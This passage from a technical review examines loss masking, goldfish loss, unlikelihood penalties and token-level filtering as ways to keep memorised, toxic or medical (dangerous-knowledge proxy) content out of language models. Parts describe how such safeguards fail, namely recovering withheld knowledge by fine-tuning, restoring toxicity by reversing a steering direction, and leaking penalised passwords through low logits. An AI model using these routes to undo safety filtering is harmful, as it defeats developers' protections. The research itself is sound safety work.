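Their preferred method is a hashed mask. A hash function maps a run of tokens to a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for that run. The method hashes the $h$ tokens before each target and drops the target from the loss if the number is below $1/k$. Wherever the same $h$ tokens appear, the mask therefore treats the next token the same way, even if the rest of the document differs.

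The window $h$ must not be too short. With $h = 7$, the hash of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" might fall below the cutoff. The mask would then drop "Power" nearly everywhere the full name occurs, and the model might never learn to finish it. A longer window also covers the words before "the", which differ from one document to the next. The mask then drops "Power" in some documents and keeps it in others, and the model learns the name from those that keep it. The same inconsistency would defeat the mask on copies of an article, because the model could learn from one copy the tokens dropped in another. The window must not be too long either, because the tokens at the start of a document have too little text before them to hash. Hans and colleagues chose 13 tokens. Runs of that length are so rare that earlier researchers treated a shared one as evidence that test data had leaked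 into training data.

Hashing is fragile in practice. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a publicly released model trained with the goldfish loss and reports a test of its recall on 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books. The test used Rouge-L, the share of the original text that reappears in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Only 22 passages scored 0.7 or more, all from works that occur many times elsewhere in the training data, such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible.

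The researchers traced the failure to small differences between copies. Their Gutenberg texts broke lines about every 21 tokens, while web versions broke them elsewhere, and the tokenizer sometimes split the same words differently. The hash covered 50 tokens, so every full window in the Gutenberg version contained a line break, and a web version with other line breaks would get an almost unrelated mask. If each version independently masks one token in four, only one token in sixteen is masked in both of two versions, and about one in a thousand is masked in all of five. Hans and colleagues had recommended standardising text before hashing it, which would remove some of these differences.

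### Where the copies break down

The first test by Hans and colleagues made memorisation as likely as possible. They took LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, and trained it for 100 further passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. Trained without a mask, the model reproduced 84 of the 100 articles word for word. With one token in four masked, it reproduced none. The masked model still matched scattered pieces of the articles roughly twice as long as those matched by a model that had not trained on them. This is expected from the toy calculation, since the model can still memorise the stretches between masked tokens.

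The second test was closer to normal pretraining. The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens of web text, into which they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times at random points. They also trained a never-shown model on the web text alone. With one token in three or four masked, the masked models' Rouge-L scores mostly overlapped with those of the never-shown model. Models trained with fewer tokens masked reproduced more of the passages.

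These results show that the mask prevents copying, but not that the masked tokens are the reason. To test this, the researchers recorded the position of the first error in each copy.

| Tokens masked | Static mask: first errors on a masked token | Hashed mask: first errors on a masked token | Share if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 94.1% | 77.6% | 33.3% |
| 1 in 4 | 92.5% | 81.4% | 25.0% |
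| 1 in 8 | 61.7% | 74.3% | 12.5% |
| 1 in 32 | 73.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 128 | 51.1% | 40.8% | 0.8% |

The last column gives the proportion of tokens that were masked. At every setting, masked tokens accounted for a far larger share of the model's first errors than this. With one token in 128 masked, they made up less than 1% of the text but accounted for 41% to 51% of first errors. This is good evidence that a model can read a word fifty times, learn to use it as context and still not learn to produce it. The share of first errors on masked tokens is below 100% partly because a model this small also fails to memorise some trained tokens.

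Two attacks on the masked models also gave results consistent with abstention. Beam search follows many candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable overall, so it can try several guesses at a missing word. With 30 candidates, it still failed to recover the passages when one token in three was masked, but it gained more over ordinary generation as masked tokens became rarer. A membership inference attack tests whether a given passage was in the training data. When the attack used the model's average loss and allowed one false alarm per thousand, it identified 97.6% of the passages for the model trained without a mask and 3.5% for the model with one token in three masked, presumably because the masked words kept the average loss high. A sharper version, which also accounts for how well the passage compresses, still identified 69.5% for the masked model, so that model had plainly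 learned the rest of each passage.

Masking hurt performance about as much as having less data would. With a quarter of the targets masked, a model had to read 26.7 billion tokens to get the training signal of 20 billion, and its loss on new text was then nearly the same as that of a model trained normally.

### Larger models

Larger models memorise more readily, so results at one billion weights may not hold for larger ones. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, repeated the test with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the data came from Project Gutenberg, including groups of 500 passages that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They masked only one token in 50, with a 50-token window for the hash.

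Without a mask, the 1B model began to show substantial recall of passages after about 64 exposures and the 8B model after about 16. At 128 exposures, the unmasked 8B model scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L for most passages. The masked models stayed below 0.4, compared with about 0.18 for unrelated texts.

It is a little surprising that such a sparse mask works. A 500-token continuation contains about ten masked tokens. If the model guessed each correctly 95% of the time, as in the toy calculation, it would get all ten right in 60% of attempts. The low scores suggest that the real $q$ is much lower for literary prose. Recall in the masked models still rose slightly with model size and the number of exposures. Larger models may guess the masked words better, or they may be better able to resume the passage after a wrong word. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

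In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) trained released models on Wikipedia for another 100 steps. The largest was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. One group of 200 articles appeared once, another four times and a third six times, while a fourth group did not appear. The researchers counted an article as memorised if the model reproduced the article's last 50 tokens exactly.

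Without a mask, models of up to 13 billion weights memorised less than 1% of the articles on average, even after six passes. The two 70B models memorised about 5% after one pass, and 47% and 67% after six. With half the tokens masked, recall fell to about the same level as for articles left out of training.

Before the experiment began, the 405B model could already finish more than 10% of the left-out articles, almost certainly because Meta had trained it on Wikipedia. Masked training did not remove this ability, and recall of the repeated articles rose slightly. Singh and colleagues attribute the rise to pretraining, during which the model had probably already memorised the tokens they were now masking.

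Recall can rise under a mask even when no masked token becomes more likely. Suppose the starting model gives each of the last 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, so it samples all of them correctly 60.5% of the time. If masked training raises the 25 tokens counted in the loss to 0.999 and leaves the 25 masked tokens at 0.99, the chance of a perfect copy rises to 75.9%.

The 405B result is the most informative of the group on whether masking is abstention. In the 7B test, the starting model reproduced none of the articles, so even strong suppression could not have lowered its recall. The 405B model could already recall some of the text. A penalty on the masked tokens should have pushed its recall of the masked articles below that of the left-out articles, but recall was about level or slightly higher. This evidence is weak because it comes from one short run and compares different articles, not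 the same articles before and after.

### From exact wording to harmful text

The goldfish experiments quite strongly support one part of the case for masking harmful text, which is that a model can read the same words repeatedly without learning to write them if the mask covers them every time. They also show that masking text later does not undo what the model has already learned from it. If a developer masks insults while fine-tuning a model that already knows them, the model will probably still know them afterwards, unless other training makes it less likely to produce them.

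Harmful text differs from a memorised article in how much of it a model can learn from other text. Even exact wording sometimes comes from other text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing passages from the training data, which goes further than masking them. They trained models, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages when only exact copies were deleted, and about 1% when partial matches were deleted too.

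The surviving passages had near-duplicates in the data, shared shorter runs of words with other documents, or followed a pattern such as counting that needs no memorising. The 40% figure is much higher than one would find for ordinary text because the researchers picked passages that a model already completed. In a further experiment, they built training sets to share no long run of tokens with a chosen text, and fine-tuning on these still taught a model to complete it. One method was to train on many shorter fragments.

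An insult or a set of instructions has far more near-duplicates than a Wikipedia article, if texts with the same meaning count. Hans and colleagues found a hint of this difficulty when they compared outputs using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning from another language model's representations of two texts. The model trained with one token in four masked produced no exact copies, the same as a model that had not trained on the passages. Its BERTScore was 75%, against 5% for that model and 97% for one trained without a mask, because it was now paraphrasing the passages instead of copying them.

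This result does not carry over directly to harmful text, because the goldfish loss masked only a quarter of each passage and the model could learn the content from the rest. Masking a whole flagged span leaves none of its words to learn from. But the model can still learn the same content from unflagged text, and a classifier that misses rewordings will leave plenty of that text unmasked.

Exact recall is also unusually easy to disrupt, because a perfect copy needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row. A model that gives the correct token a probability of $q = 0.95$ at each masked position will almost never produce such a copy. But a model can write an insult without copying its training text exactly, for example by writing "useless" where the text had "worthless". The very low recall rates in these tests therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a model trained with masked insults is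 to write one.

The last difference is that the goldfish mask looks only at the words before a target, so whether it drops the target doesn't depend on what the target is. In the earlier example, twenty of a hundred sentences with the same opening continued with an insult. A random mask that dropped one in four targets would leave about fifteen insults among 75 counted continuations, which is still 20%. Masking the insults themselves left almost only harmless continuations and an insult probability near 2.4%. Because the goldfish loss never creates that imbalance, it is a clean test of abstention, but it doesn't test how masking harmful words indirectly lowers their probability.

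## Experiments with toxic text: masking against penalties

The goldfish experiments could not show whether masking harmful words makes a model less likely to produce them. Two research groups have trained models with the loss masked on toxic text. Both also trained models with a penalty on toxic text, so their results show what a penalty achieves beyond masking and what its drawbacks are.

### Toxic Reddit posts late in pretraining

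Wang and colleagues added toxic text to OLMo 1B's pretraining from checkpoint 737 to the end. With the original settings, this stretch took 1,020 steps and about 4 billion tokens. OLMo's developers had filtered its training data, a collection called Dolma, for toxicity, so the model had been trained on little toxic text before this point. The researchers replaced randomly chosen Dolma documents with Reddit documents from 2023 that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. These contained about 212 million tokens, roughly 5% of the tokens in this stretch.

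A document that fails the filter can still consist mostly of harmless sentences, so the researchers scored each sentence from 0 to 1 with the classifier Dolma's developers used. They used the scores to sort the tokens into three bands. The five models they compared differ in how training treated each band.

| Model | Score below 0.0001 (97M tokens) | Score 0.0001 to 0.99 (81M tokens) | Score above 0.99 (34M tokens) |
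|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent |
| Low-risk Baseline | trained normally | absent | absent |
| Toxic Baseline | trained normally | trained normally | trained normally |
| Masked | trained normally | masked | masked |
| Unlikelihood | trained normally | trained normally | penalised |

The mask covers every sentence that the classifier rated even slightly suspicious, which is 54% of the Reddit text. The penalty covers only the worst 16%, because penalising the sentences in between slightly damaged the model. Wang and colleagues explain that many of those sentences are harmless, and that wrongly penalising normal text does more harm than wrongly masking it. The two models therefore differ in more than the loss on flagged words, because the penalised model also trained normally on 81 million tokens that the masked model got no signal from, some of them presumably mild insults.

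The researchers trained each model three times, with different data orders and different selections of Reddit text. They then gave the models 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of prompts that tend to draw out toxic writing, and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automated classifier.

The models wrote these continuations by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The toy model, which gives "friend" 66.5% and "worthless" 9.0%, would write "friend" every time, even if training raised "worthless" to 30%. A toxicity score based on greedy decoding therefore reflects a change in the probability of an insult only if the change is large enough to make a toxic word the model's first choice.

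### Did toxicity fall below its starting level?

The Toxic Baseline generated significantly more toxic text than any other model, and the control generated the least. Neither the mask nor the penalty reduced toxicity below the control's level.

The starting model has no toxicity score, but the control is a reasonable substitute because it was trained for only 1,020 more steps, all on filtered text. If the developers saved checkpoints at even intervals, those steps are about 1/700 of the whole run, and the model's toxicity can hardly have changed much during them. So the mask kept toxicity below the fully trained model's level but probably not below the starting model's. The same holds for the unlikelihood loss, although it is a form of suppression.

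Wang and colleagues conclude that their method improves a model's understanding of toxic text without making its output more toxic. The claim about output is a little stronger than their results support, since the model trained on no Reddit text produced the least toxic output. The claim about understanding has better support, as both the masked and the penalised model recognised toxic comments better than the Toxic Baseline.

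The gradient equations may explain why masking did not lower toxicity here. This model had trained on filtered data, so it presumably already produced few insults. When a word is rare, one missed insult outweighs many harmless continuations. A cautious threshold reduces misses, but a classifier that reads one sentence at a time can still miss an insult that depends on the sentence before it.

The penalised model trained normally on the middle band, which rewarded it for any insults there. This may have cancelled part of what the penalty achieved on the worst sentences. The experiment therefore can't show how masking and the unlikelihood loss compare when they cover the same words.

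A second test varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 to 320 million tokens, in shorter training runs of 1 billion tokens. Toxicity rose with the amount of Reddit text in both the Toxic Baseline and the masked model, but much less in the masked model. At the largest setting, almost a third of the training text came from Reddit, so even a low rate of missed labels would have meant training on many insults. The informal style of harmless Reddit posts could also have made coarse language more likely. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring points may be noise.

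The unlikelihood loss gave as good a trade-off as the mask when the data contained little toxic text, but the mask gave a better one as the amount grew. If the researchers kept the same bands in this test, the penalised model trained normally on more text from the middle band as toxic text increased, which would help explain the difference.

### Choosing tokens by their influence

Coalson and colleagues trained their models from scratch on unfiltered web text, which left much more room to reduce toxicity. Their method, IF-Guide, chooses which tokens to penalise by estimating how much each one contributes to toxic output, whether or not the token itself looks toxic.

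The estimate comes from influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. For token $j$ of the training data, the score is

$$S_j = (g_{\text{tox}} - g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p_j$$

The last factor is the direction in which normal training on token $j$ moves the weights. The vector $g_{\text{tox}}$ is the direction that makes toxic completions more likely, averaged over about 20,000 examples, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the corresponding vector for harmless completions. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse emphasizes directions in which the loss is flat and the weights can move easily. The exact matrix is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximate it.

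Without $H$, the score would be a dot product of two gradients, like the similarity $\mathcal{K}$ in the gradient equations. A high score means that learning to predict this token would make the model more likely to write toxic text elsewhere. Subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$ keeps punctuation and words like "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity, from getting high scores.

The selection then proceeds in three steps:

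1. Mark every token whose score is in the top 1%.
2. Rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores, so that documents dense with marked tokens come first.
3. Go down the ranking and select each marked token with one neighbour on either side, until the selection reaches 20 million tokens, or 2% of the data.

Scoring a billion tokens with a Llama model of 1 billion weights takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor for training AI models. Lower numerical precision, larger batches and a smaller model (Pythia-160M, with 160 million weights) cut this to 7.5 hours. Tokens selected with the small model worked almost as well for training larger models.

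### IF-Guide against filtering

The researchers trained four models from scratch, three of them from the Pythia family, with four passes over 1 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained the same models on filtered data. For toxicity filtering, they used a classifier called Detoxify to find toxic examples and replaced each whole example with clean text. They also graded the final models with Detoxify, which should favour this filter.

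The researchers sampled 25 short continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts and took the highest toxicity score among the 25. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of these highest scores over all prompts. They also report the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. Both measures are far more sensitive to small probabilities of toxic text than a score based on greedy decoding. If each continuation had only a 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of prompts would still produce at least one toxic continuation.

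| Model | Untreated | Toxicity filtering | IF-Guide | Perplexity, untreated | Perplexity, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 25.84 | 26.77 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 20.80 | 21.88 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 18.74 | 22.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 17.83 | 23.01 |

Columns two to four give expected maximum toxicity, and the last two give perplexity on non-toxic web text. In every model, the penalty reduced toxicity far more than filtering did. A simpler filter, which removed examples containing any banned word, did worse than Detoxify, with scores from 0.413 to 0.458.

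The penalty worked less well on implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes and veiled insults in ordinary language. On a classifier trained to detect it, Pythia-1B scored 0.548 untreated, 0.404 after toxicity filtering and 0.245 with the penalty. The penalty cut implicit toxicity by a factor of about two, compared with five on the standard classifier. This gap fits what the gradient equations predict for insults in plain words.

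### Is removal insufficient?

Coalson and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that removing tokens is not enough, because models may still learn from the remaining toxic content. In the experiment behind this claim, however, they removed whole training examples. They scored the examples with plain influence functions, without the subtraction or the ranking of documents, then deleted the highest-scoring ones and retrained Pythia-160M. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%.

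These results are stronger evidence against the score than against removing examples. In the same paper, the Detoxify filter also removed whole examples, yet cut the toxicity of Pythia-160M by 39% without raising perplexity. Replacing the plain score with a good classifier helped more than deleting half the corpus.

An appendix to the paper contains a better test of the claim, which varies the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, on Pythia-410M. The weight is normally 1. Setting it to 0 removes the penalty but still masks the loss on the same 2% of tokens that IF-Guide penalises.

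| Pythia-410M | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.571 | 0.575 | 20.80 |
| Toxicity filtering | 0.356 | 0.334 | 20.60 |
| Mask ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 20.78 |
| Penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.135 | 0.085 | 21.88 |

Masking cut expected maximum toxicity by almost half without changing perplexity. That was about 60% of the reduction from the penalty, which raised perplexity by 5%. The claim is therefore partly right, since masking the selected tokens leaves a fair amount of toxicity in the model. But much of IF-Guide's advantage over the untreated model comes from choosing the right tokens and no longer training on them.

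The toxicity probabilities can be converted into rough rates per continuation by assuming that all prompts are equally risky, which they are not. On that assumption, the untreated model would write toxic text in about 3.4% of continuations, compared with 1.6% after filtering, 1.2% with the mask and 0.35% with the penalty. The mask would then prevent about two thirds of toxic continuations and the penalty about nine tenths.

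Masking reduced toxicity relative to the fully trained model. The filtered model is the closest comparison to a model that never saw the toxic text, and the masked model was somewhat less toxic than that. This doesn't show that masking works better than removal, because the examples to filter were chosen with Detoxify and the tokens to mask were chosen with influence scores. A single score for a whole example can also miss a short insult in a long document, which token-level scores can catch. Separating the effect of masking from the effect of selection would require deleting the same 20 million tokens and training again.

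The penalty probably does better than the mask because the selection is incomplete. Toxic words outside the selected 2% still train the model to produce them, and masking does nothing to counter this. A penalty does, because similar contexts share weights, so penalising the selected words also makes the missed ones less likely. This would also explain why penalising only 5 million tokens gave an expected maximum toxicity of 0.32, about the same as masking 20 million.

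### What penalties cost harmless text

In the Reddit experiment, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless unseen text. The baselines, the masked model and the penalised model all scored between 10.82 and 10.83 on Dolma text, so neither treatment did general damage. The differences were larger on non-toxic Reddit posts.

| Model | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|
| Control | 18.78 |
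| Toxic Baseline | 17.41 |
| Low-risk Baseline | 17.19 |
| Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

Every model that trained on Reddit text learned to predict it better than the control. The masked model did as well as the Low-risk Baseline, so toxic sentences in its context did not make its predictions worse. The penalised model improved only about half as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unlikelihood loss makes the model less likely to write anything that resembles Reddit, including its harmless parts.

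The gradient of the unlikelihood loss suggests a likely mechanism. The classifier flags whole sentences, so the penalty falls on every word of a toxic sentence and pushes hardest on predictable words like "of" and "the". In "You are a waste of space", the model might give "of" a probability of 90% after "waste", and the penalty would push it down ninety times harder than a rare slur at 1%. Normal training then has to restore "of" in harmless posts, and some damage may remain, which masking the sentence avoids.

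Negated log-likelihood, the penalty in IF-Guide, pushes hardest on the slur instead, but in the experiments by Coalson and colleagues it also made models worse at predicting non-toxic text, especially the larger ones. Perplexity on that text rose by 4% in Pythia-160M, 5% in Pythia-410M, 19% in Pythia-1B and 29% in Llama-3.2-1B. The penalised Pythia-1B predicted harmless text slightly worse than the penalised Pythia-410M, despite having more weights. The researchers attribute this to their small training set and expect the effect to shrink with the far larger amounts of data that commercial developers use, but they could not test that at full scale.

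Small changes to the settings could also have large effects:

- At $\lambda$ above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly. Expected maximum toxicity exceeded 0.80, which is worse than with no treatment at all.
- Penalising 25 million tokens instead of 20 million lowered toxicity a little further but raised perplexity from 21.9 to 26.33.
- Selecting two neighbours on each side of a marked token, where the standard setting takes one, increased the toxicity probability from 0.09 to 0.45. The researchers blame the harmless words that the wider window swept in.

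The same errors would do less harm with a mask than with a penalty, because the model can usually still learn a mistakenly masked harmless word from other text. The exact boundaries of a flagged span therefore matter less for a mask, though missed insults remain a problem for both methods.

The increase in perplexity almost disappeared when Coalson and colleagues applied the penalty to models that had already finished pretraining. They trained these models on up to 800 million more tokens, penalizing the selected ones. Expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. One of the models, Pythia-2.8B, had originally trained on a different collection of text, so the method did not require penalizing the same tokens that had made the model toxic.

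Unlike the runs from scratch, these runs also started from models that could already write toxic text, and the penalty made them much worse at it. The researchers did not try the mask in this setting, where it would be most informative.

### What a model can learn from a penalty

Penalising a word changes the model's weights in a way that depends on the word. So in a sense the model must learn which words to avoid, and that knowledge might appear in some other form. A mask at the output does not cause this kind of update.

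Coalson and colleagues looked inside the penalised Pythia-1B with two methods, whose results differed somewhat. The first applies the model's output vectors to the hidden states of its middle layers, to see which words each layer already favours. On 426 prompts where the untreated model predicted a toxic next word, that model began to favour toxic words around the tenth layer. In the penalised model, the average probability of those words never exceeded 0.004 at any layer. The researchers conclude that the penalised model avoids toxic concepts entirely.

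The second method computed a toxicity direction by subtracting the average final-layer hidden state over harmless prompts from the average over toxic ones. Adding multiples of this direction to the hidden states should make a model more toxic, and subtracting them should make it less toxic. This held for the untreated model, whose expected maximum toxicity went from 0.47 to 0.69 over the range tested. In the penalised model, adding the direction changed nothing, but subtracting it raised the score to 1.0.

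Coalson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a direction that actively suppresses toxicity. If so, the model still distinguishes toxic words from others, and reversing a single direction is enough to make it produce them. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalised model has no toxic concepts. A score of 1.0 doesn't prove that it wrote fluent insults, though, since the unstable models that only repeated tokens also got very high scores.

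Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, directly tested whether a model can use such knowledge. The concern came from adversarial training, in which developers look for a model's worst failures and train against them. Some of those failures may contain secrets, such as a leaked password or an unpatched security hole, and the model might later write a secret it had seen only in text it was trained to avoid.

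In the test, the secrets were passwords of 16 tokens, each token drawn at random from a set of 26. A model that knows nothing about a password gives each token a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%. The test had 2,560 forbidden passwords, each of which appeared 60 times in training, and it used Pythia-160M in three phases:

1. The model trained normally on random passwords that followed the word "regular", until it guessed at chance level.
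2. The model trained with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The preferred text was always a random password and the rejected text a forbidden one, both after "regular". This taught the model to give the forbidden passwords extremely low probability, which it could do only by memorising them.
3. The model trained normally on 95% of the forbidden passwords after a different word, "reverse", while the second phase's training continued alongside.

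The other 5% of the forbidden passwords never appeared as text for the model to produce. The experiment tested whether the model would produce them too after "reverse", because it had learned that "reverse" calls for the passwords it otherwise avoids.

It did so slightly. At the most favourable point in the third phase, each token in these passwords had an average probability of about 4.3%, 13% above chance. The result held over eight runs with different random passwords, while random passwords that the model had not memorised stayed slightly below chance. The increase makes a whole 16-token password about seven times as likely as chance, but the probability of guessing one is still practically zero.

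The effect also appeared only in some of the Pythia models, only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the forbidden ones, and only when the two contexts had different prefixes. Roger also had to freeze half of the network during the second phase to keep the memorised passwords usable in other contexts. (The paper describes the frozen half as the second in one place and the first in another.) Most importantly, the third phase rewarded the model for producing most of the forbidden passwords, which no developer would do on purpose. Something similar could happen by accident if the penalised text contains useful material, such as working code that the model sees nowhere else, and later training rewards the model for writing working code.

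Forbidden passwords can also leak in a simpler way, without a third phase. Roger points out that a user who can see a model's logits could look for tokens with abnormally low scores. After the second phase, the model has learned to avoid the correct next token of a forbidden password, so the lowest score among the 26 options reveals it.

Masking the same passwords would leave very little of them to extract from the model. Nothing else in the data predicts a random password, so the model's probability of guessing each letter should stay at about 1/26, unless the labelling misses a copy of the password.

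## Experiments that withhold a field of knowledge

A model can learn a random password only from text that contains it. Facts about diseases and drugs appear in news reports, biographies and cooking advice, so a model that doesn't learn a fact from one source may learn it from another. Unlike masking passwords, masking a whole field therefore shows how much a model learns from reading the masked words and how much it learns from relevant text that the labels fail to mark for masking.

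Rathi and Radford ran the most thorough test of this kind. They wanted to know whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, out of a model. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to withhold medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

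### How the medical experiment worked

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. In early trials on ordinary web text, even the largest models did poorly on medical tests, which would have left little to withhold. Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes from scratch, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At each size, they compared four treatments:

- The unfiltered model trained on everything.
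- Document filtering dropped every page that a classifier judged to be medical.
- Masking applied a loss mask to individual medical tokens.
- Removal replaced those tokens with placeholders.

"Medical" covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or wellness. The models therefore trained normally on a good deal of text close to medicine.

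Labelling single tokens is difficult because a word like "virus" is medical in one article and about computers in another. The researchers used Gemma 2, an already trained Google model with nine billion weights, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to a recognisable theme. About 600 features responded to medical themes. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already counted as medical. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

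This procedure took too much computation to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. About 11% of the small classifier's labels disagreed with the original ones. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) with recall (the share of medical tokens that it flags).

About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore both removes harmless text and leaves medical text behind. When the researchers varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million weights, token-level labels raised the loss on medical text as much as document-level labels did and did less damage to the models' performance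 on biology.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express their main result as a compute slowdown. Suppose training a filtered model takes an amount of computation $C_f$ and gives a certain loss on medical articles. An unfiltered model could reach the same loss with a smaller amount, $C_b$. The slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

If the filtered model took 1,000 units of compute to train and an unfiltered model needs 10 to predict medical articles equally well, the slowdown is 100. The researchers found $C_b$ by plotting the unfiltered models' loss against their compute on logarithmic axes and reading off the compute that matches the filtered model's loss.

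At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The paper plots a curve for masking but gives no number. The slowdown for masking must be above 30-fold, because token-level filtering beat document filtering at every size, according to the text. It is probably well below 7,000-fold, since the paper's headline figure is for removal.

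Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. If loss fell with an exponent of 0.1 (an illustrative value), a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a medical loss about 2.4 times as high, and a slowdown of 30 to a loss about 1.4 times as high.

The figures can also be expressed as model sizes. Each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-weight model with document filtering predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million weights, and the one with removal about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the unfiltered line below that size and is better read as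 "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

The slowdown also grew with model size, which Rathi and Radford describe as filtering becoming more effective with scale. Part of this follows from how they define the measure. If the medical loss of unfiltered models falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-\alpha}$, and that of filtered models falls more slowly, as $C^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, then the slowdown grows in proportion to $C^{1-\beta/\alpha}$. If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, a hundred times more compute multiplies the slowdown by ten. The filtered model still gets better at medicine as it grows, even though it falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, so a developer concerned with the absolute level of dangerous knowledge can't conclude that scale makes the filtered model safer.

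### Tests that do not reward or punish medical words

Rathi and Radford call raw loss a measure "privileged" by loss masking. The medical loss measures how much probability the model gives to each medical word in the test articles, which the researchers had cleaned of unrelated tokens with the same labelling method. The mask withholds training on exactly those predictions, so a masked model could have a high medical loss because it never learned to write the words, even if it learned a lot about medicine from reading them. The gradient equations predict something like this for a word that is never a counted target.

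Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem, because the model answers with a letter. If a masked model had learned from reading that insulin lowers blood sugar, it could pick the right letter without writing "insulin". The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-weight models on 122,000 such questions, mostly from school-level science and reading tests. They then tested the models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, a set of clinical questions in the style of the American licensing exam.

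All the filtered models scored around chance on both tests, far below the unfiltered model. They did about as well as it did on general science and the humanities, though token-level filtering slightly lowered biology scores. So the masked model's high medical loss did not come only from avoiding medical words, since it also learned too little from reading them to help it pass an exam.

In the second check, the researchers trained the same models as chatbots and asked them common, open-ended health questions from the HealthSearchQA dataset. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was relevant, fluent and correct. Token-level filtering made answers three to four times less likely to be relevant or fluent. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correct answers in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. On general, non-medical instructions, the filtered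 models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

In the sample answers, the models used medical words when a question contained them, but almost always wrongly. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the masked model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media, while the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The masked model also described an arterial thrombus, a blood clot, as an infection of the heart and liver, and it associated Covid with temperatures below freezing, apparently because it took "a cold" to refer to the weather.

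These answers fit abstention well. The masked model repeats words from the question, as it learned to do from ordinary text, and fills in the rest with patterns from non-medical writing. A model trained to suppress medical words would avoid them or steer away from the question.

### Masking against removal

The masked model and the removal model trained on the same documents with the same labels, but only the masked model read the medical words. Comparing them therefore comes close to measuring what reading alone teaches.

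A model seems to learn a little from text it reads but isn't trained to predict. When Rathi and Radford later fine-tuned the largest models on medical articles, the removal model needed about four times as many tokens as the masked model to catch up with the unfiltered one. They also trained the models to refuse health questions. Compared with the unfiltered model, the removal model then refused twice as often and the masked model slightly less often.

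One pair of sample answers supports the same conclusion, though a single answer from each model is weak evidence. The models were asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected. The masked model gave advice on managing diabetes through diet and exercise, while the removal model talked about therapy and the importance of empathy. The masked model had at least connected the question with diabetes and sugar, perhaps from masked medical passages. It could also have learned the connection from wellness articles, which the labels did not flag.

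In a separate test, the researchers fitted simple classifiers to the hidden states of small models, with 61 million weights, to see how well those states distinguished different kinds of text. Models with token-level filtering separated medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model did, but they were much worse at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. This is roughly what one would expect if a model learns about masked words only by predicting the harmless words that come later. Knowing that a passage is medical often helps predict those words, but knowing which branch of medicine it belongs to rarely does.
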